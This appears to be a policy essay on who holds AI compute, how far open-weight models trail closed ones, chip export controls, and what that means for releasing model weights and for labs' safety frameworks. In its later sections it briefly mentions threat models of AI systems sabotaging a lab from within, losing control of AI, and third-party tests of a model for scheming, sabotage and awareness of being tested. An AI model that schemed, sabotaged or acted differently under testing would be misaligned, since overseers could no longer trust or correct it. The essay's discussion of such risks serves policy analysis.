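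For work that needs a private or modified copy of the model but little retraining, a group can rent bare chips and load the weights itself. The group then controls the model without owning hardware. The cloud company can see who is renting, but it normally can't see what the model is doing. A week on the B300 server costs about $14,600 at the market rate. Many university groups could pay that once for an important project, but few could pay it every week.

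## Who holds compute, and what they could use without the release

A group that rents eight chips for a week has very little compute compared with the leading labs. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips into this unit by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it can be misleading. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 15% of an H100, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

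### The largest American labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
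| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the number in operation worldwide at roughly 16 million, so these labs used a little under two-fifths of the total. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between the labs and everything else.

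OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed around $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2025, it used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers.

When Lambert visited Moonshot AI, he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents, and the Moonshot researchers were shocked. His figure was offhand and may be too high, since half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be enough to give only about 290 people 3,000 each. But even 300 each would be 75 times what a typical academic in the 2024 survey could use.

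### China's chips and Chinese labs

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese organizations had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
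| Rental in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk made a second estimate from the compute that Chinese models need and got nearly the same total. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports another estimate, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, which would put China near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

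These are national totals, so a single lab has far less. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. If all three paid similar prices, the two Chinese companies had fewer than about 120,000 H100-equivalents between them.

Chinese developers describe the shortage in similar terms. Moonshot said on social media in February that it was acutely short of computing resources, and appealed for more providers, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026). Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that Chinese labs talk about their limited compute "all the time". Companies that want more chips have a reason to complain, but Moonshot also turned away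 new subscribers in July, which is harder to explain without a real shortage.

Lambert notes that until recently the labs had fewer customers to serve than American labs, which partly compensated them because a larger share of their compute could go to training. Kimi K3's popularity has probably reduced that advantage. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* finds that Chinese start-ups are also seeking more capacity by renting from domestic cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and building their own data centres.

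### Chips outside the labs

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, so their share would be around 14 million. Much of this compute is already used for other companies' work, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

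The compute held by states is harder to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the big American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers, but has no separate category for other governments, universities or individuals. Subtraction gives a rough upper limit on what these groups hold. About 5.8 million H100-equivalents are outside the five cloud companies. Of these, about 1.8 million are in China and 0.6 million belong to SpaceXAI, which leaves around 3.4 million for smaller cloud companies, other businesses, every other government and all the world's universities.

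A start-up's compute depends on its budget. At the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour, $10 million pays for about 420 H100s running for a year, while Anthropic had the equivalent of nearly 2,900 times as many. The typical academic has four GPUs, about a hundredth of the start-up's total, and many individuals have one chip or none.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a recipient gains from a release also depends on what other models it could use. For many, the main alternative is a paid service running a better closed model, so it matters how far the released model lags behind.

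| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lambert's judgement after the launch of Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
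| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The overall lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cunningham and colleagues' rough upper estimate is that each point raises a researcher's productivity by 9%. At that rate, 8 points would roughly double it.

In the British figures in Clark's newsletter, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by 4.3 months on 70 tests of specific hacking skills, but by almost seven months on a simulated attack that required chaining many steps.

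The two newest estimates of the lag, both from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are longer than the overall average. They cover narrower skills, so they don't show that the lag has grown. The last two rows of the table come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks. The private tests may give the longer lag because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. If so, public scores make open models look better than they are, and the lag in everyday research is probably towards the longer end of the range.

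A lag in months also matters more when progress is fast. On the furniture test, which asks models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA products, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 36 percentage points.

Two recent tests are closer to research. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes an experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which agents had to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material. The agents planned their own heating experiments and used a simulator that sometimes left out part of the real physics. When it did, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models could handle the missing physics when allowed to reason for longest, but open models couldn't handle it at all.

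The other test, FrontierML, gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. According to Clark, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 45.4 points with $10 and by 58.8 with $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, raised it by 25.5 and 29.6, and a human researcher by 56 and 66.1. The open model achieved less with $200 than Opus 5.5 did with $10. It also gained only about 4 points from twenty times the money, compared with about 13 for Opus 5.5 and 10 for the human.

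All these comparisons use models that customers can buy, so they understate the leading labs' own advantage. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A lab can use such a model for research months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Epoch AI points out that developers that train on closed models' outputs would also have less to learn from if the leading labs kept their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

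### What each recipient would otherwise use

| Recipient | Likely alternative to the released weights | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own better models | A design to study |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Their own models, which ranked below Kimi K3 in July 2026 | Possibly a stronger AI researcher that no competitor can withdraw |
| Other Chinese labs | Their own models or an older open one | A stronger AI researcher, on limited chips |
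| Cloud companies | Models from labs that rent their chips | A product to sell, and a model for their own research |
| States with chips but no leading model | A paid service, if its supplier and the American government allow it | Independence from the supplier |
| Start-ups | A paid service or an older open model | Lower prices and freedom to retrain |
| Universities | A paid service or an older open model | Access to the model's internal workings |
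| Individuals | A paid service or a small open model | Lower prices and more choice of host |

Someone with a lot of compute and no comparable model would probably gain the most. In the two-recipient example, a rival in that position gained more than the small group, while a rival that already had the model gained nothing.

In July 2026, several of these recipients were in the United States. Lambert ranked Kimi K3 third among the labs' best models, behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of those of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. At the end of 2025, the last three used about 3.2 million H100-equivalents between them, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China. They also compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, so relying on either for AI researchers would be risky. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which suggests that it has more chips than its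 own lab can use well, though it may just find renting more profitable.

These companies may have gained less than their chip counts suggest. Lambert was comparing public models, and a lab may use something better internally. Google probably left this group in the autumn, when it launched its Gemini 4 models. The FrontierML results also suggest a smaller gain, since K3.1 Pro did little better with a larger budget. If that held for budgets of millions of dollars, owning a huge number of chips would add little to what the model could do, but the test stopped at $200. The test also left the model to work alone, and a company with good researchers could direct it better.

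ByteDance, whose Doubao Pro model appears inefficient, may be in a similar position in China. ChinaTalk says the largest unknown in its figure for rented compute is ByteDance's joint cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek have strong models but probably far fewer chips. They would gain from a rival's better model, but only by the difference between that model and their own.

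The cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot in September to host Kimi and share the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). If they used their chips for their own research instead, they would give up rent from labs that run better models.

Most states that have chips but no leading model can probably buy access to a closed model that does research better than K3.1 Pro. The states least able to do so are those the United States treats as adversaries, and American export controls also limit their access to chips. Fewer states than one might expect therefore have many chips but no access to a good model. The number could grow if American labs or the US government cut off model access for a country that has already built data centres.

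For small groups that can already buy access to Claude or GPT, a release mainly lowers the price and allows retraining. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Older open models cost even less, at $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, and start-ups were already using them. The coding software company Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

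Groups that can't use a closed service gain much more, because their alternative is the previous open model. They include researchers in countries that the closed labs don't serve, and anyone whose work requires access to the weights. A rough calculation assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of compute and labour, and that each point on Epoch AI's index makes labour 9% more productive. A lab with plenty of chips whose own model is 2 points behind the released one would then make 9% more progress, while a small group whose best available model is 8 points behind would make 41% more. The lab would still gain more in absolute terms if its output had been more than about five times the group's. If the lab were also 8 points behind, both would gain 41% and the ratio of their outputs wouldn't change.

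So the candidate answer is right about absolute gains, provided the recipient has no comparable model, can't buy one and has spare chips. Few organizations meet all three conditions, and a company can stop meeting them after one successful training run. Groups with few chips and no access to closed models gain at least as much in proportion to what they could do before.

How long these gains last depends on how soon another developer releases a similar model. Within days of Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba announced a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters, whose weights it also planned to publish. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, many recipients might have waited only weeks or months for something similar. It would matter far more if every leading open developer stopped publishing weights than if only one did.

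### What could change who has the chips

American rules on chip exports affect how much Chinese recipients can do with any open model. A January 2026 rule set conditions for licensed sales to China, including that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

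Chinese companies could still rent chips. Firms such as Singapore-based Megaspeed International filled data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

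BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It restricts shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

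Rental is the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, at 36% of the total. If the rule ended all rental, China's compute would fall from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. The actual effect will probably be smaller, at least at first, because the rule targets shipments and many of the chips are already in place. It also depends on how strictly the Commerce Department enforces the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act, TechSpot reports.

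The rule could also slow some recipients with no ties to China. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers with a headquarters or parent company in the United States. A Brazilian start-up that wants its own chips to run an open model may therefore face delays that the local branch of an American company can avoid.

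Smuggling weakens the export controls, but nobody can measure well by how much. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. It rose to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips may be less useful in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia hardware, including the Blackwell generation, which export controls restrict, according to three people who spoke to The Information. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* says that the company pieced together capacity from several cloud providers. Moonshot wants its next model, K4, to be much larger, so it needs more of the same chips.

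Moonshot may soon have more money to spend on compute. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) argues that American policy restricted chips but not capital. Reports put the company's planned share sale at $3 billion to $5 billion. Even if Moonshot spent all $5 billion on compute, that would be a tenth of OpenAI's commitment for 2026.

Chinese production could eventually matter more than smuggling or rental. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted, though how well its chips perform in practice is uncertain. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman find that Chinese hardware is catching up on several measures, but they expect Chinese chipmakers to face major bottlenecks. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

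Research-capable models could make Chinese chips more useful. Researchers in Shenzhen have released AscendGYM, which tests how well AI agents can speed up programs for Huawei's chips. Clark reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, followed by GPT-5.6 and then GLM-5.3, an open model. A recipient with plenty of slow or awkward hardware could therefore use a downloaded model to get more out of it. Again, the largest holders of such hardware would gain most.

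Small groups could try to combine their chips over the internet. Even with four H100s each, about 30,000 academics would have to take part to match a tenth of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. They would also struggle to train one large model together, because the chips in a training run normally exchange updates at every step, and sending a model the size of Kimi K3 over the internet once can take hours. They would have to exchange updates rarely or train a much smaller model.

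Separate experiments don't have this problem. In ten hours, a hundred academics with four H100s each could supply the 4,000 GPU-hours that Locus used on PostTrainBench+. Each would test different ideas and share only the results, though it would be hard to get them all to agree on what to test.

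## What each answer implies for decisions to release weights

If most of the gains from a release go to organizations with a lot of compute, governments can still limit its effects afterwards by controlling chips and cloud rental. If the gains spread to thousands of small groups, those controls do little, and the release is the last point when anyone can easily decide who gets the model. The leading American labs' safety policies hardly address this difference. They cover models that can carry out AI research, but deal mostly with theft and with keeping control inside the lab.

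### The labs' thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 on 15 April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google and Anthropic describe security using five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Roughly, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and level 4 should stop most operations by the best state hackers.

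| Developer | Threshold for AI research | What should follow | Recipient's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's own High standard | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research | No further development until OpenAI has set adequate standards | Not mentioned |
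| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Security close to RAND level 4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Not mentioned |
| Google, "acceleration" | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 | Not mentioned |
| Google, "automation" | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Level 4, across the whole industry | "Adequate", without a figure |

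OpenAI's main concern is that research could speed up until the company's oversight can no longer catch new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI. Its High level requires only security controls for models that help with AI research, but for models that help with biological weapons or hacking it also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access.

These thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a way to codify its newer practices as of 28 September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for AI research.

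Anthropic's policy comes closer to addressing who else might use the model. Once a model passes the policy's threshold, Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that no user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It doesn't promise to meet this standard if competitors don't. The emphasis on theft is fairly new. When Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, it wrote that its threat models for AI research "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

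Anthropic's definition of doubled progress reflects the compute bottleneck. If better methods and more chips normally multiply effective compute by nine in a year, doubled progress would mean multiplying it by 81 in the same time. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a stock-market filing on 10 November, citing its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, while agreeing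 that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to ten months, so within about a year of Anthropic building a model that meets the threshold, open-model developers may have to decide whether to release similar ones.

But an open model that matched Anthropic's wouldn't double the pace of progress for everyone who downloaded it. All three labs define their thresholds by what a model does for their own staff, on their own chips. Google defends this by saying it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This approach is a sensible way to estimate the most anyone could gain, but it gives little idea of what a university with 32 rented chips could do.

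Of the three, only Google links the danger to compute. It warns that unrestricted access to a fully automated researcher could let someone "with adequate computational resources" reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time. The dispute is almost entirely about how much compute is adequate. At the lower threshold, Google argues against very strict security because it expects acceleration to come from models built into a lab's workflows, which makes the weights alone less useful to a thief.

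### Theft and publication are different problems

Google's reasoning about chemical and biological weapons suggests how a lab could take the likely beneficiaries into account. For a model that helps people make such weapons, Google recommends security only somewhat above level 2, partly because the people who would gain most have few resources and probably couldn't steal the weights from a well-defended company.

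The same reasoning, applied to AI research, leads to different advice under each answer. If groups with a lot of compute gain most, the likely thieves are states and large rivals, some of which employ excellent hackers. Level 4 security is then worth its cost, and publishing the weights would give those thieves what the security was meant to protect. If small groups gain most, stronger security would make little difference to them, because few of them could have stolen the weights anyway. Publishing the weights would make a very large difference to them.

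A release could weaken safeguards at other labs, even those with no use for the weights, and this effect doesn't depend on how many chips anyone has. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each leave themselves room to relax if others are less careful. Google may accept weaker security if similar models elsewhere have weaker protection, or if it decides that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead, or to match competitors that all have strong safety measures. Neither condition would hold if someone else published an equally capable model without such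 measures.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

These three labs keep the weights of their strongest models private, so other developers currently make the decisions that matter most for open models. These are mainly Chinese labs, but they also include companies such as the American start-up Thinking Machines, which released Inkling under a permissive licence in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its documentation much shorter than is usual for an American lab.

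Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a fuller account of the safety tests. The company's own staff tested Inkling and a smaller version for knowledge of dangerous weapons and hacking, for willingness to help with a broad range of misuse, and for its responses to harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
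| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users and children |
| FAR.AI | Help with mass-casualty weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, so Thinking Machines trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions performed about as well as existing open models, and the company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

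The tests don't cover AI research ability, although Thinking Machines had used Inkling to help fine-tune itself. Apollo's tests come closest, but they assess whether the model might misbehave, not whether it can design and run experiments. The gap probably mattered little in this case, since Inkling was well behind the frontier and Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3 less than two weeks later. But the same tests wouldn't reveal if a model was much better at research. Cost is a weak reason to leave research ability out, because a full PostTrainBench evaluation takes less than $1,000 of GPU time, plus the cost of running the agent.

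To work out who stands to gain from a release, a developer would need more than a single score. It would help to test the model at several compute budgets, as FrontierML does, up to the largest the developer can afford. If the results keep improving steeply with more compute, the release favours recipients with many chips. If they level off early, small groups can get most of what the model offers.

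Thinking Machines' standard for release is also relative: it asked how much Inkling would add to the models people could already download. That is the right question for a single decision, but relying on it every time is risky. Suppose that four developers in turn each release a model 2 points better on Epoch AI's capability index than the last. At the rough upper estimate of 9% more research productivity per point, each release adds only about 19%, which its developer can fairly call modest, but the four together roughly double productivity. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier, and that its approach will have to change too.

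The company hopes that developers can remove some dangerous abilities before release. Much of biology consists of specific findings and protocols, so leaving certain documents out of the training data may keep a model from learning them. Early experiments are promising, though a capable model might work out what it was never shown. Removing the ability to do AI research looks much harder, because it relies on the same coding and reasoning that make a model useful.

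### If groups with a lot of compute gain most

If this answer is right, a government worried about a release should first consider controlling access to chips. Controls on chip sales and overseas rental would also become more effective as AI takes over research. In the earlier example of two recipients, with an elasticity of 1, halving the larger rival's compute cuts its output from 100 to about 71 when people do the research. Once the released model does nearly all the work, halving the compute also halves the number of AI researchers, so output falls from 1,583 to about 792.

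The new American rule is unlikely to end all of China's overseas rental, which makes up 36% of Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. If it did, Chinese research output would fall by roughly 20% with human researchers and 36% with AI researchers, treating the country as a single lab. The gap between the two figures would be smaller if many of the AI researchers were duplicating each other's work.

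The main worry would then be competition between a few well-equipped labs and states, and a few parties can at least try to reach an agreement. *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical paper by MIT and Columbia researchers that Clark summarises, models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both. If trust is low, they always race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Closer monitoring can backfire, because a firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

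If a release brings one or two more companies to the frontier, the others there have to trust their promises too. The paper covers only two firms, but a third or fourth seems unlikely to make agreement easier. This is a reason to be cautious about releasing weights even if small groups would gain almost nothing from them.

### If small groups gain too

A small group can do useful work with less compute than chip controls are designed to catch. A week on a server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $14,600, and one coding session through a host costs about $7. To keep such a group from using the model, a government would have to vet almost everyone who rents a server or buys access from a host, and even then the vetting wouldn't cover people who run smaller models on their own machines.

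So the decision to publish matters most, and nobody can reverse it. But a single developer can't achieve much by holding back if another is about to publish a similar model. Google makes a similar point about its own security recommendations, which it thinks will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". A serious attempt to limit releases would need the agreement of several Chinese labs, and probably of the Chinese government.

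Chinese policy could move in that direction. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, described a conflict between the security risks of open models and an innovation strategy that depends on them. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the newspaper that as open models approach the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that they are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". He didn't name AI research as one of the risks. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 19 days after the article appeared on 8 July, and K3.1 Pro's in the autumn, so no restriction had stopped the release of the strongest Chinese models by then.

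China might also restrict releases for competitive reasons. If compute decides who gains, each strong Chinese release helps American companies that have more chips but weaker models. But a ban would make Chinese labs lose customers, influence, and the outside hosts that make up for their shortage of chips. Everyone else would lose most of the best open models, so for now Beijing's decision matters more to small groups than any American lab's safety framework.

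### Wide gains as a reason to publish

Many people who expect small groups to gain think developers should publish weights for that reason. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, only a handful of companies might know how to train and run AI, and others would find it harder to understand, change or help govern the technology. It also points out that researchers know how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights. Clark, despite his worries, writes that the treatment of open models will define how much "individual sovereignty and liberty" people have with regard to AI.

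This argument needs the same premise as the fear of misuse by small groups. Someone who thinks compute decides almost everything can't also expect releasing the weights to spread power widely. In the two-recipient example with an elasticity of 1, the release reduced the rival's lead over the small group from 500 times to 99 times. The small group gains a lot, but the rival is just as dominant in any direct contest. On that view, the release might raise the number of companies at the frontier from two or three to five or six. Some people would see that as a worthwhile check on the leaders, and others as a more dangerous race.

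If small groups gain a lot, the disagreement is partly about values. The same increase in research ability could let a university finish safety research that no company would pay for, and let another group build something harmful. Better estimates of the elasticity of substitution won't show whether misuse by many is worse than abuse of power by a few, but they could show whether either side is exaggerating what a small group can do.

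Thinking Machines proposes a compromise in which a developer widens access in stages. Trusted security teams might use the model first, then the public through a monitored service, then customers who retrain it on the developer's machines. The developer would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. The company says hosted retraining provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider watch for misuse and cut off access. It has an interest in saying so because it sells such a service, Tinker.

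The claim is fairly plausible for groups with few chips, since they would have to rent hardware anyway. Hosted access restricts recipients with a lot of compute much more, because they can't run thousands of private copies on their own machines. Staging is therefore attractive to anyone who thinks compute-rich recipients are the main danger. It does less for people who worry about concentration of power, because the provider can still refuse a customer or change the terms.

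### Proposals that don't depend on the answer

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 ideas for preparing for automated AI research. According to Clark, they fall into seven categories. None of the category headings is specifically about open weights, but the dispute affects how much the ideas in several categories could achieve.

| Category | If groups with a lot of compute gain most | If small groups gain too |
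|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated AI research | Reports from a few labs cover most of it | Reports from those labs still give warning of what open models may soon do |
| Government capacity to understand and respond | Officials can follow a few labs and large data centres | Officials also need to watch hosts and new releases |
| A risk strategy that speeds up defensive and commercial uses | Useful | More urgent, because attackers soon have similar models |
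| Verification technology | Inspectors could check the largest data centres | Inspectors can't check thousands of small users |
| Resilience | Useful | Probably the most important category |
| Extending the American lead | Chip controls can help | Chip controls slow only the larger users |
| Options for international cooperation | A few parties can negotiate | An agreement also has to cover publication of weights |

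Transparency, government expertise and resilience are worthwhile under either answer. The case for extending the American lead is strongest under the first. Even then, it isn't obvious that fewer Chinese releases would extend that lead, since some American companies benefit from those releases.

The institute's proposals would also let governments move compute and talent towards running models and building applications. That could slow the largest labs' research and make hosted models cheaper for small groups, which would change who gains from a release without anyone having to withhold the weights.

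Testing models for research ability before release also makes sense under either answer, because the developer can't take the weights back if it guesses wrong. Checks on customers at the big hosts help in both cases too, although they catch fewer people as small models improve. Less obviously, so does public money for researchers' compute. Universities need that money to get much from an open model if compute is the bottleneck, and if the bottleneck was skill, a good open model removes part of it and they will probably run short of compute next.
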